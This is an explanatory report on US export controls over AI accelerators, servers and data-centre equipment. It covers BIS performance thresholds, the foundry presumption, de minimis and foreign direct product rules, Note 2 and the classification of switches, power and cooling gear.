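
### The January 2026 limits for China and Macau

A chip qualifies for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the main type of working memory, and the total covers HBM as well as any separate memory chips.

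BIS named two chips that meet both limits, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well below both, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, far above the TPP limit.

The MI325X has a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second, and its TPP is just below the limit of 21,000. National Law Review gives the TPP as 20,919, while other sources give 20,800. The difference is probably rounding, since an 8-bit speed of 2,600 trillion operations a second gives 20,800 and 2,615 trillion gives about 20,920. If the higher figure is right, a clock speed 0.4 per cent higher would put the chip over the limit and return it to a presumption of denial, though no customer would notice the difference in use. Any numerical limit creates cases like this, and BIS seems to have set this one just high enough to include AMD's chip.

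Because the margins can be so thin, BIS does not rely on the data sheet alone and requires an independent laboratory to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The laboratory also checks interconnect bandwidth, a measure of link speed that BIS stopped using as a threshold in 2023. Applicants must report it, but BIS sets no limit on it.

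The other main conditions concern quantity and users. For a given product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP that the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. This cap also discourages models made specially for China, because a chip like the H800, which Nvidia did not sell in the United States, could not meet the condition.

The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, and must describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. Unless BIS agrees otherwise, the buyer may share model weights trained on the chips only with parties named in the application. Most of these conditions depend on what the buyer tells the seller,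 and BIS has no way to test a customer list before the sale as a laboratory can test a chip's bandwidth.

### The foundry presumption

All of these calculations require knowing what the finished chip can do, and the factory that makes it often does not know. Most AI chips come from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. A separate company, called an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), may then package the dies.

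From 2023, BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that this test was inadequate, because chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 limits. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine them into a faster product. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might be unable to check the product's performance, because its contract could bar it from examining the design file, and performance is hard to determine from such a file.

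BIS wrote that the risk was "not hypothetical". A few months earlier, the research firm TechInsights had found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, although Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019. News reports traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

The same month BIS reversed the burden of proof. It told foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a until someone shows otherwise. The procedure works like this:

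1. The foundry looks at its own manufacturing process. If it makes a logic chip at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, it has to presume that the chip is a data-centre accelerator under 3A090.a.
2. It then looks at the designer. An approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption by attesting that the chip is below the limits.
3. If the designer has neither status, a company that packages the chip may be able to attest to what is in the finished product. This can be the foundry itself, working outside Macau and Country Group D:5, or a packager on a list that BIS approves. A total below 30 billion transistors overcomes the presumption. For a chip without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
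4. If none of this works, the presumption stands and the foundry has to treat the chip as it would an H100.

The company estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all the dies in the package. HBM matters because few products other than accelerators need memory that fast, so a chip without it is less likely to be an accelerator.

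Approved designers are companies that have applied to BIS and passed review by the End-user Review Committee, a group of officials from several US departments. The first list included Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Authorised designers have not gone through that review but are headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, whose members are mostly US allies. Their status is temporary. In April 2026 BIS extended the deadline to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

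### What changed in November 2026

Under BIS's November rule, a foundry or packager can no longer use the third step, clearing a chip by its transistor count, if the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries with the new licence requirement. National Law Review advises foundries to check both locations. BIS also requires a licence for any destination when a foundry or packager ships a 3A090.a chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

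Foundries had been working under the presumption since early 2025. The practical change is that many designers lost the easiest way out of it. Some press coverage gave the impression that the presumption was new. For example, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes BIS as extending controls from high-performance AI chips to all chips.

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi announced its XRING O1 phone processor in 2025. The chip has about 19 billion transistors and no HBM, and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. Under the January 2025 rules, an approved packager could have cleared it by counting its transistors. Since 19 November 2026, TSMC has had to presume that such a chip is a data-centre accelerator. Xiaomi cannot be an authorised designer, so either Xiaomi needs approved status or TSMC needs a licence, even if the chips go to a phone factory outside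 China.

The effects were almost immediate. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers that deliveries would pause while they applied for licences. An industry source told the newspaper that BIS would probably approve phone chips, but the process could cause long delays. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that Chinese designers will mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

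The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held orders from non-Chinese designers, though TSMC had not confirmed this. Israel is in Country Group D:4, and its designers cannot be authorised. Those without approved status should therefore expect immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

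BIS had a reasonable technical case for narrowing the rule. Nvidia says the H100 has 80 billion transistors, which works out to about 200 points of TPP per billion. At that ratio, a chip with only 24 billion transistors would reach a TPP of 4,800, yet it would be well under the 30 billion limit that used to exempt chips from control. A dishonest designer could therefore have had a controlled chip made and passed the transistor test, though that does not mean many did. Closing the gap also burdens many ordinary phone and car chips. Whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how quickly BIS processes the licences, and there was no evidence on that in the first weeks.

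### How good a test is peak speed?

A limit on peak speed has practical strengths. TPP follows from the number of arithmetic units on the chip and how fast they run, so a laboratory can check it and different people will get the same answer. It is also relevant to training, where nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Because TPP is a property of the hardware, a seller cannot deliver a slow chip and later use software to speed it past the limit, unless some of its arithmetic units are merely switched off.

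Memory is the most serious omission. When a model answers a question, the chip generally has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each word or part of a word that it produces. For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, dividing the chip's memory bandwidth by 70 gives a ceiling on how many it can write each second for one user:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling per second, one user |
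|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 69 |

On this measure the H20, which is below every limit in 3A090.a and .b, beats the H100. The H100 and H200 differ by more than 40 per cent on it, although they have the same TPP. This is a simplified case, because operators usually serve many users at once, which makes arithmetic speed more important. The H100 would also be far better than the H20 for training. But the US government evidently took the problem seriously. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed licences to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government began to grant licences that summer.

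TPP will probably become a worse guide to a chip's usefulness if computing speed keeps pulling ahead of memory bandwidth.

Peak speed also doesn't measure how much of that speed a buyer can use. As the worked example of a training run showed, the number of Blackwells needed depends heavily on the average share of peak speed they reach. That share varies with the software and the engineers' skill, while TPP stays the same. A per-chip limit also doesn't account for quantity, since it is the same for one H200 as for a million. BIS addresses quantity separately, through the cap on sales to China and through aggregate TPP, which adds up the TPP of the chips a customer has access to.

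BIS defends its rules mainly as workable. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and another that companies would have to analyse tens of millions of items. BIS (2023) rejected the first claim but simplified the calculations anyway. Similarly, it preferred to base the foundry presumption on the manufacturing node because a foundry can verify it immediately. A test based on how well a chip trains a real model might be more accurate, but the result would depend on the model, the software and the person running the test, and a seller would have good reason to make the chip look slow.

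Defenders can also point out that BIS does not have to capture everything in one number. It has added density, memory and transistor counts as problems appeared, and the January 2026 limits apply to speed and memory bandwidth together. This is fair, but each addition came after companies had found the gap. Chinese buyers had about a year to order A800s and H800s before BIS closed that gap, and the chips that arrived in the meantime stayed in China. BIS itself cited the risk of stockpiling as a reason for putting its 2022 rule into force quickly.

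## When does one controlled chip make a whole server or cluster controlled?

BIS applies the 3A090 thresholds to individual chips, but data-centre operators rarely buy loose chips. A manufacturer mounts several accelerators on a board and builds the board into a server with processors, memory and network cards, often in a different country from the chip factory. The server's exporter then needs to know whether the chip's control still applies.

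Under a long-standing interpretation in the EAR, one controlled chip normally would not make a whole server or cluster controlled. An exporter classifies an assembled machine as a whole, and the permission that covers the machine also covers its normal and usual parts. For example, an exporter would classify a factory robot that contains a controlled sensor as a robot. The main condition is that nobody may build a part into a machine to avoid a licence. BIS therefore has to write a specific rule when it wants a part to change the status of the product that contains it, and it has written several for AI hardware.

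Some of these rules determine how an exporter classifies a server, and so whether the sale needs a licence. Others determine whether a server built abroad is subject to the EAR. An exporter needs to check both. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. A foreign-made server can also match the description of a controlled one and need no US licence, if no rule gives BIS authority over it.

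This section's example is a server that a factory in Mexico assembles with eight H100s. TSMC makes the H100s in Taiwan to Nvidia's design, and every other part is foreign. The server sells for $300,000, of which the H100s account for $240,000.

### Containment: 4A090 and the .z paragraphs

ECCN 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip that meets the limits in 3A090.a. Paragraph .b does the same for chips in the middle band in 3A090.b. An electronic assembly is a group of connected electronic parts that a technician can replace as a unit, such as a circuit board.

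One controlled chip is enough, and BIS does not add up the TPP of separate chips for this purpose. The example server has a combined TPP of 126,656, but it would fall under 4A090.a even with a single H100. A server with eight data-centre chips of TPP 1,500 each would be outside the entry, even though their total of 12,000 is well above the 4,800 limit for one chip.

The control on a chip extends to each stage of assembly. A board holding eight H100s falls under 4A090.a, and so does the server built around it. A complete GB200 rack does too if a supplier sells it as one computer, and the licence for the rack then also covers its power shelves. 4A090 does not apply to an identical power shelf ordered separately, because the shelf contains no accelerator.

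There is no ECCN for a cluster, and connecting an ordinary server to a controlled one does not change the ordinary server's classification. In the cluster of 1,134 racks described earlier, the racks would be classified under 4A090, but the storage servers beside them would not, even though the operator could not train a model without storage.

BIS wrote 4A090 for computers that no other entry covers, but most servers also encrypt data, which puts them under the encryption entries. One of these, 5A992, covers mass-market encryption products, which exporters can send to China without a licence in most cases. To deal with this, BIS added .z paragraphs in October 2023 to the entries where an AI chip or server might otherwise belong. The seven hardware entries are 3A001 (electronics), 4A003, 4A004 and 4A005 (computers), and 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992 (information security). The example server would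 probably be 5A002.z or 5A992.z, depending on its encryption functions.

Which code applies makes little difference to the buyer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes recent guidance in which BIS treats 3A090.a and .b, 4A090.a and .b, and the related .z items as one class for sales to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau.

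BIS controls servers that contain certain chips, but it did not write an equivalent rule for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). 3A090.c covers an HBM stack on its own, but 4A090 does not cover a server full of H20s, although each H20 contains several stacks. BIS brought the H20 under control in 2025 by notifying Nvidia directly.

### "Specially designed" parts

A different test, "specially designed," extends control from a product to its parts. Many ECCNs cover equipment together with the components that meet this test. One example is 4A003, an older entry for high-performance computers.

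BIS adopted its current definition of "specially designed" in 2013, after years of complaints that exporters needed military licences for trivial parts. In 2010, President Obama gave the example of brake pads for the M1A1 tank, which needed a licence even though they were nearly the same as a fire engine's. The new definition has two steps, which lawyers call "catch and release".

An item is specially designed if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance or function described in the entry. A part or accessory is also caught if it is for use in or with a listed item. On its own, this second test would include every screw in a controlled server.

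The release then removes a part if it meets any one of six conditions:

- The US government has formally determined that the part belongs under a different, suitable entry or is EAR99.
- It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar simple hardware.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part in an uncontrolled product that is already in production.
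- Its developer intended it for both controlled and uncontrolled products.
- Its developer made it as a general-purpose part, with no particular product in mind.
- Its developer intended it only for products that are uncontrolled or controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons.

For the last three, the company needs documents from the time of development. Two identical fans could therefore be classified differently if only one manufacturer kept its design records.

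The definition of "specially designed" does not decide the status of the example server, because 4A090 depends on containment. By choosing containment, BIS gave up coverage of some hardware that the definition could reach. If the Mexican factory also sold empty boards made only to hold eight H100s, a "specially designed" test would probably catch them, since they have no use in an ordinary server and meet none of the conditions for release. Containment would not, because the boards have no chips on them. The seller would still have to check older entries such as 4A003, but BIS left the empty boards out of 4A090 and relied on controlling the accelerators a buyer would need to fill them.

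### The value of US parts

BIS needs a basis for authority over a server built abroad, and one basis is the value of the server's US parts. Before March 1987, any amount of US content brought a foreign-made product under the regulations, according to BIS's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008). The US government then introduced a minimum.

Under this test, a foreign-made product is outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than a set percentage of its value. That limit is now 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, a short list of heavily embargoed countries that includes Iran, North Korea and Cuba. China is not on that list, so the usual limit for a server going to Shanghai is 25 per cent, the same as for one going to Paris.

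BIS gives the method of calculation:

1. The company finds the ECCN of each US-origin item incorporated in the product.
2. It counts only the items that would need a licence if someone shipped them, on their own, to the product's destination.
3. It values those items at the fair market price in the country where it makes the product.
4. It divides the total by the fair market price of the product where it is sold.

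A US part counts as incorporated only if it is essential to the functioning of the foreign equipment, customarily included in its sale, and reexported with it. The value test therefore contains a small function test, whose first condition is close to the procurement definition of an essential component. A spare accelerator in the same crate would not count as incorporated, and would remain a US-origin item subject to the EAR on its own.

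The H100s in the example server are designed in the US, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and BIS's instructions count only US-origin content. Unless the chips acquired US origin in some other way, none of their $240,000 value counts, and the value test gives BIS no authority over the server, even though it consists mostly of Nvidia chips.

With accelerators made in the United States, the share for a sale to China would be 80 per cent, as calculated earlier. To bring the share down to 25 per cent, the seller would have to add enough foreign parts to raise the server's value to $960,000. Reaching the 10 per cent needed for Iran would require a value of $2.4 million. The fair-price rule makes it harder to inflate the value on paper by overpricing a cheap chassis.

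BIS denies de minimis treatment to certain products. One is a foreign-made computer that exceeds an older performance limit, contains US chips from ECCN 3A001, and is going to one of a group of countries that includes China. Others include some encryption technology and, for countries in Group D:5, products with US military or satellite parts. As of April 2026, BIS did not generally deny de minimis treatment to products containing US-origin 3A090 chips, so the ordinary percentages applied to most foreign-made AI servers with such chips.

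Manufacturers can also leave out some US content under what lawyers call the second incorporation principle. Pillsbury's *Commerce Department Clarifies Second Incorporation Rule* describes it as a long-standing but unpublished BIS policy, which the agency confirmed in a September 2009 advisory opinion. If a Taiwanese company builds a US network chip into a network card and the Mexican factory buys the card for its server, the factory does not have to count the chip, because the Taiwanese company had already built it into a foreign product. *United States Re-export Jurisdiction Clarified for Non-U.S. Products*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, calls the opinion the first written guidance to allow this. The principle makes compliance much simpler for a server maker with thousands of parts, but it also means US content can drop out of the calculation after one stage of assembly.

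### How the chips and the server were made

BIS's authority over the example server comes from the foreign direct product rule. The advanced computing version of the rule, introduced with the first AI chip controls in October 2022, has two conditions, one on the product and one on its destination.

The product must be an item in 3A090, 4A090 or a .z paragraph, or certain related technology. It must also have one of two links to the United States. Either it is the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and in a listed ECCN, or a foreign plant made it using essential equipment that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. Essential equipment includes testing machines.

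In effect, BIS applies a component test to the factory. TSMC's plants in Taiwan depend on deposition, etching and inspection machines from US companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. One essential machine is enough to meet the test, whether it was built in the United States or abroad. Nearly every advanced chip factory has at least one such machine, so the rule covers almost any chip that meets the performance limits.

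The destination condition is now met almost automatically. It requires the seller to have "knowledge" that the item is going to a covered destination. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product (FDP) and De Minimus Rules* (2022) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and that BIS can infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. But since January 2025, under the text of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, every location in the world has been a covered destination, so a seller who knows the item is being shipped anywhere meets the condition. BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026.

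Each H100 in the example is therefore subject to the EAR from the day TSMC makes it. The server is in 4A090 or a .z paragraph, so it meets the first part of the product condition, but whether it also has one of the two links depends on the Mexican factory. If the factory works from Nvidia's controlled design files, or tests servers on equipment made with listed US technology, the server may itself be a direct product. If the factory does neither, its operator could argue that the server is not a direct product.

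BIS's rule for chip-making tools is broader than its advanced computing rule. A foreign tool going to China can be subject to the EAR if it *contains* a chip from a plant with US equipment, even if the factory that assembled the tool has no US equipment. The advanced computing rule lacks that wording, and a lawyer for the Mexican factory could cite the difference as evidence that BIS left it out deliberately.

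The argument would not help the factory much, because the eight H100s remain subject to the EAR inside a foreign server, and selling the server means selling them too. BIS anticipated this when it drafted the destination condition, which also covers chips that a manufacturer will build into a computer. The factory would need a licence to send the server to China, but not to send it to an ordinary German customer with a German parent company.

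A part can also become controlled because of the cluster it will go into. A separate direct product rule covers foreign-made goods that will go into a supercomputer in mainland China or Macau. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet, or about 1,200 cubic metres. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) About 3,000 H100s would reach the 32-bit threshold. Unlike the advanced computing rule, the supercomputer rule does not require the foreign item to be in a particular ECCN. An ordinary processor from a factory with US equipment could therefore come under the EAR if it will go into such a supercomputer. A separate end-use rule then determines whether the sale needs a licence.

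### Note 2 and the "see-through" provision

The calculation of US content has a gap that matters for the new data-centre control in section 744.24. The control applies when a seller knows that advanced chips or servers are going to a data centre that gives companies based in Group D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. Because it is an end-use control, it may require a licence even in a country where the chips could normally go without one.

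Suppose a company in Japan builds servers with accelerators made in the United States and sells them to a German data centre that rents 13 million TPP to a Chinese AI company. Under the second step of the calculation, the Japanese company counts only US parts that would need a licence for Germany. BIS tells companies to ignore the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR, including section 744.24, when deciding this. Sending the accelerators to Germany does not in itself require a licence, so the counted US share is zero, although the accelerators account for most of the server's price. Without a special rule, the value test would not bring the server under the EAR, and the new control could fail to cover it.

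Note 2 to section 744.24(a)(1) closes this gap. According to Holland & Knight, reexporters and in-country sellers may not rely on de minimis for foreign products that incorporate covered US-origin items if they have reason to know "at any point in the chain" of a restricted use. That chain includes the foreign product's development, production and use. The Japanese company could then need a licence to sell the servers to the German data centre.

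Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that Note 2 "effectively establishes a 'see-through' provision", because BIS looks through the foreign product to the US parts inside it. The phrase comes from US arms export rules, under which a single US military part can keep a foreign weapon or satellite under US control. BIS already had a version for military and satellite parts going to Group D:5 countries, but Note 2 depends on how the product is used and can apply in any country.

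Law firms summarise the restriction's scope slightly differently. Holland & Knight ties it to what the reexporter or transferor has reason to know. Morrison Foerster refers to knowledge "at any point in the supply chain", which could suggest that one company's knowledge affects companies further along. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says more simply that the restriction covers incorporated US items without a de minimis exception. The difference matters when a server reseller knows nothing about a customer's tenants but the board maker two stages earlier did. Holland & Knight's narrower reading seems the safer description of the reseller's own legal duty, since BIS normally ties liability for an end-use control to what the seller knew.

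Note 2's wording about the chain also appears to stop companies from using the second incorporation principle to avoid the data-centre control. If a US accelerator goes into a Taiwanese board and that board goes into a Japanese server, the server maker could normally leave the accelerator out of its calculation. Under Note 2, the number of stages should not matter once the seller knows of the restricted use.

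Note 2 matters most for accelerators made in the United States, because the foreign direct product rule already covers those made in Taiwan. This distinction was almost theoretical until TSMC began making Blackwell wafers in Arizona in 2025. It is unclear whether a chip made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan counts as US-origin. Either way, without Note 2, moving production to the United States could have had the strange result of making it easier for a foreign server to escape the control.

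The Diffusion Rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the most powerful chips, so US accelerators formally counted as controlled content almost everywhere. When BIS removed that requirement in November 2026, the share of content counted as controlled for a country like Germany fell to zero.

### Replacing the accelerators

Now suppose the Mexican factory replaces the eight H100s with foreign accelerators that have a TPP of 1,500 each. Their manufacturer uses a 28-nanometre process with planar transistors, so the foundry presumption does not apply. The server now sells for $100,000, and its only US part is a $2,000 network card made in the United States. The buyer is an ordinary company in China.

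Containment does not apply, because no chip in the server meets the limits in 3A090. The advanced computing direct product rule does not apply, because the server is not in 3A090, 4A090 or a .z paragraph. The server also contains no covered item for Note 2. The network card and the value test remain to be checked.

If the card is in 5A992, the mass-market encryption entry, it needs no licence for China on its own, so the counted share is zero. If it is in 5A002, the stricter encryption entry, it counts for 2 per cent. Eight such cards would come to 16 per cent, and the factory would need 13, or 26 per cent, to pass the threshold.

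Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, encryption hardware can lose de minimis treatment if it does not meet certain conditions. For a 5A002 card, the main condition is that it qualifies under a licence exception for encryption products, which for some types requires a BIS classification first. A $2,000 card that fails this condition makes the whole server subject to the EAR. The sale might still not need a licence, because that would depend on the server's own classification.

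The table shows the result for each version of the server, assuming that the network card meets the encryption conditions and that, unless stated otherwise, no buyer is on the Entity List or has a Chinese parent.

| Server and buyer | In 4A090 or .z? | Counted US share | Which rule decides? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Taiwan-made H100s, China | Yes | 0% | Direct product rule, then containment | Yes |
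| Eight Taiwan-made H100s, ordinary German company | Yes | 0% | Direct product rule, then destination | No |
| Eight US-made H100s, China | Yes | 80% | Value share, then containment | Yes |
| Eight US-made H100s, German data centre above the limit for Chinese customers | Yes | 0% | Note 2 | Yes |
| Eight uncontrolled accelerators and a US network card, China | No | 0% or 2% | Value share | No |

The result in the last row could depend on the buyer. Separate direct product rules for Huawei and some other companies on the Entity List can bring foreign-made goods under the EAR even if no AI entry covers them. If TSMC or another company using US equipment made the server's chips, a sale to Huawei could need a licence.

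### Do the rules catch ordinary products?

Industry mainly objects that containment treats a product with one controlled chip like a machine built for training. After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement covered any system containing one or more of the affected chips. These included the RTX 4090, so a gaming PC with one could come under the same controls as the example server, which has about 24 times the TPP.

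BIS kept the containment test but made exceptions based on the chip's market. It exempted slower consumer chips and let faster products that were not for data centres, such as a PC with an RTX 4090, use the Notified Advanced Computing exception. Ordinary laptops and most gaming PCs were therefore outside the controls, but exporting the most powerful ones still involved paperwork.

A more lenient containment test would have been easy to evade. If BIS controlled only servers with eight or more accelerators, a supplier could sell servers with seven. If it exempted products with a non-AI purpose, buyers could remove the chips. In late 2023 the technology press reported that Chinese workshops were moving RTX 4090 processors from gaming cards to boards better suited to servers. The reports do not show how many chips reached AI developers, but they support BIS's decision to treat a controlled chip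 the same way whether it is sold alone or inside a finished product.

Companies also object to the work of tracing parts. In 2022 one commenter warned of having to analyse tens of millions of items. This is a real problem for distributors, who may know a server's model number but not how a factory made each chip. BIS offers a model certificate in which a supplier confirms that an item would be subject to the EAR under one of the direct product rules. The certificate is voluntary and does not replace the buyer's own checks. In August 2026, its paragraph on advanced computing still described the narrower set of destinations that applied before January 2025.

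Foreign manufacturers can also stop buying US parts. Satellites are the usual precedent. Under the arms export rules, a US component could prevent a European company from launching a satellite on a Chinese rocket. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled US parts. When the US government later moved most commercial satellites to BIS's rules, it kept the ban on de minimis treatment for Group D:5 countries but allowed the ordinary percentages for most others.

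The comparison is weaker for AI servers. A satellite maker could find European replacements for many US components, but a server maker that wants to avoid the direct product rule needs accelerators from a factory without US equipment, and few such factories exist. Note 2 creates a more direct incentive to avoid US-made accelerators, although Taiwan-made ones would be no less controlled. The risk is probably greater for ordinary parts such as network cards, because foreign suppliers are easy to find and a cautious manufacturer may prefer to avoid the calculation.

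BIS has not yet answered objections to Note 2 itself, because its comment period runs until 19 January 2027. In the rule, BIS defends the data-centre control as "a logical extension of existing controls", since companies based in China already needed a licence to receive the same chips directly.

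## Are networking, power and cooling equipment controlled?

Exporters don't need a licence to ship most of the equipment that surrounds the accelerators in a training cluster to ordinary commercial buyers, even in China. The main exceptions are some very fast switches, which the United States controls based on their technical capabilities, and networking products that encrypt data.

The November 2026 rule did not change this pattern. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a measure on "chips and servers", and the changes that Holland & Knight describes concern those items. The classifications below come from the August 2026 eCFR text of the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of ECCNs. eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.

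### Switches, network cards and optics

Paragraph 4A003.g, which is older than the AI chip rules, comes closest to controlling an AI network. It covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes a second in one direction. A 400-gigabit port carries 50 gigabytes a second each way, 25 times the threshold, and even the 25-gigabit ports common in ordinary servers exceed it. The threshold therefore excludes very little, and a switch's classification depends on its purpose.

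InfiniBand switches are strong candidates for control because their makers developed them largely to join computers into supercomputers. General-purpose Ethernet switches are weak candidates because companies use the same models for email and web traffic. Ethernet switches designed for AI clusters fall in between, and their makers' design records could matter as much as their speed.

Scale-up switches such as Nvidia's are also designed to make many chips work as one, but 4A003.g excludes internal connections such as backplanes. The switch trays in a GB200 rack plug into a backplane, so a seller could argue that they are internal. But each compute tray has its own processors and could count as a separate computer. This matters only when someone ships a switch tray on its own, such as a spare, because a complete rack falls under 4A090 or a .z paragraph.

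A 4A003.g switch needs a licence for China and Russia but not for most US allies. A licence exception called GBS also covers many other countries. A US company could therefore ship the switch to Malaysia without a licence, although since November it has needed one for the accelerators the switch connects.

Switches outside 4A003.g usually fall under the telecommunications entries. The stricter of these, 5A001, does not control data-centre switches or optical transceivers by speed. It covers goods such as radio jammers, underwater communications and equipment hardened against nuclear explosions. It also covers optical fibre, but only in lengths over 500 metres that can withstand a test stress of 2 billion newtons per square metre, about three times the stress at which manufacturers test ordinary fibre. Data-centre transceivers and plain switches therefore normally fall under 5A991, a residual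 entry that matters mainly for exports to heavily sanctioned countries.

Entry 4A003.g exempts network cards by name, as "network access controllers". Networking equipment can still be controlled for its encryption under entry 5A002, which covers equipment that keeps data confidential with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits, as all the standard modern methods do. A switch is exempt if it uses encryption only for its own administration, such as protecting an engineer's login, but not if it encrypts customers' traffic.

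Nvidia sells some of its network cards in two versions, with encryption enabled or disabled. The two versions could fall under different ECCNs, although they move data equally fast. The encrypting version may still reach a private Chinese buyer without a licence, through the exception for encryption products or as a mass-market product in 5A992. The encryption control serves a different purpose from the AI rules and is a poor guide to whether a card will help train a model.

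Exporters also have to check the buyer. BIS requires a licence for many lightly controlled items, including those in 5A991 and 5A992, when the exporter knows the items are for a military end user in China.

### Power and cooling

Transformers, backup batteries, pumps and heat exchangers generally have no entry for data-centre use and are EAR99. Some generators have entries that matter only for a few sanctioned countries. Russia is an exception, because since 2022 BIS has required licences for broad classes of industrial and electrical goods going there.

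A few entries written for nuclear programmes come close to covering data-centre equipment. Entry 3A226 covers direct-current power supplies that can deliver at least 100 volts and 500 amperes for eight hours with output steady to better than 0.1 per cent. A 33-kilowatt GB200 power shelf supplies about 660 amperes, but at only about 50 volts. Nvidia has announced 800-volt racks, whose supplies would meet the voltage threshold, but computers do not need such a steady output. For cooling, BIS gives the example of 2A226, which covers valves of at least 5 millimetres that have a bellows seal and are made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys. Data-centre cooling systems have little need for such valves.

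Custom parts are harder to classify. A cold plate, the metal block that carries coolant across a chip, may fit only one accelerator board. Entry 4A003 includes "specially designed" components for high-performance computers, and a plate with no other use may meet that definition because none of its exclusions apply. Under the entry's licence table, national-security controls apply to computers, assemblies and interconnects, and only anti-terrorism controls apply to everything in the entry. On that reading, an exporter could still send the plate to China without a licence, unless it was for a supercomputer.

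BIS uses power and cooling as evidence about a buyer. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes guidance from May 2025 that lists warning signs for sellers of advanced chips. One is a data-centre operator that cannot confirm its site has the electricity, cooling or floor space to run the chips, which may mean that they are going somewhere else. The guidance also advises extra scrutiny of sites able to run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, which is about 80 GB200 racks, or 5,800 accelerators. Five racks draw little more than 0.6 megawatts but exceed the 12 million TPP threshold in the new data-centre control, so a seller who relied on the power figure alone would miss many sites above that threshold.

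The table shows the likely export-control status of each part when a US exporter ships it separately to a civilian buyer in China, leaving aside the Entity List and the supercomputer control.

| Part | Likely classification | Basis of any control | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up switch | 4A003.g, if it joins separate computers | Speed and purpose | Probably |
| InfiniBand switch | 4A003.g | Speed and purpose | Probably |
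| General Ethernet switch | 5A991, or 5A002 if it encrypts traffic | Encryption, if any | Usually not |
| Network card | 5A991, 5A992 or 5A002 | Encryption, if any | Usually not |
| Optical transceiver | 5A991 | None that applies to China | No |
| Transformer or backup power | Mostly EAR99 | None | No |
| Standard liquid-cooling equipment | Mostly EAR99 | None | No |

### The supercomputer end-use control

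Under section 744.23 of the EAR, a part that needs no licence for a Chinese office may need one for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, in a version dated February 2025, applies the rule when the exporter knows that a listed item will help build, run, install, maintain or repair a supercomputer in Macau or Country Group D:5. The rule also applies if the item will go into a component or piece of equipment for one.

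The list includes chips in 3A991 (an entry for less sensitive electronics) and computers, electronic assemblies and components in 4A003, 4A994, 5A002 and 5A992, among other entries. An ordinary server processor, an encrypting network card or perhaps the custom cold plate can therefore need a licence. Items classified as 5A991 or EAR99 are not on the list, so the rule does not cover a plain optical transceiver or a transformer, even if the exporter knows which supercomputer it is for.

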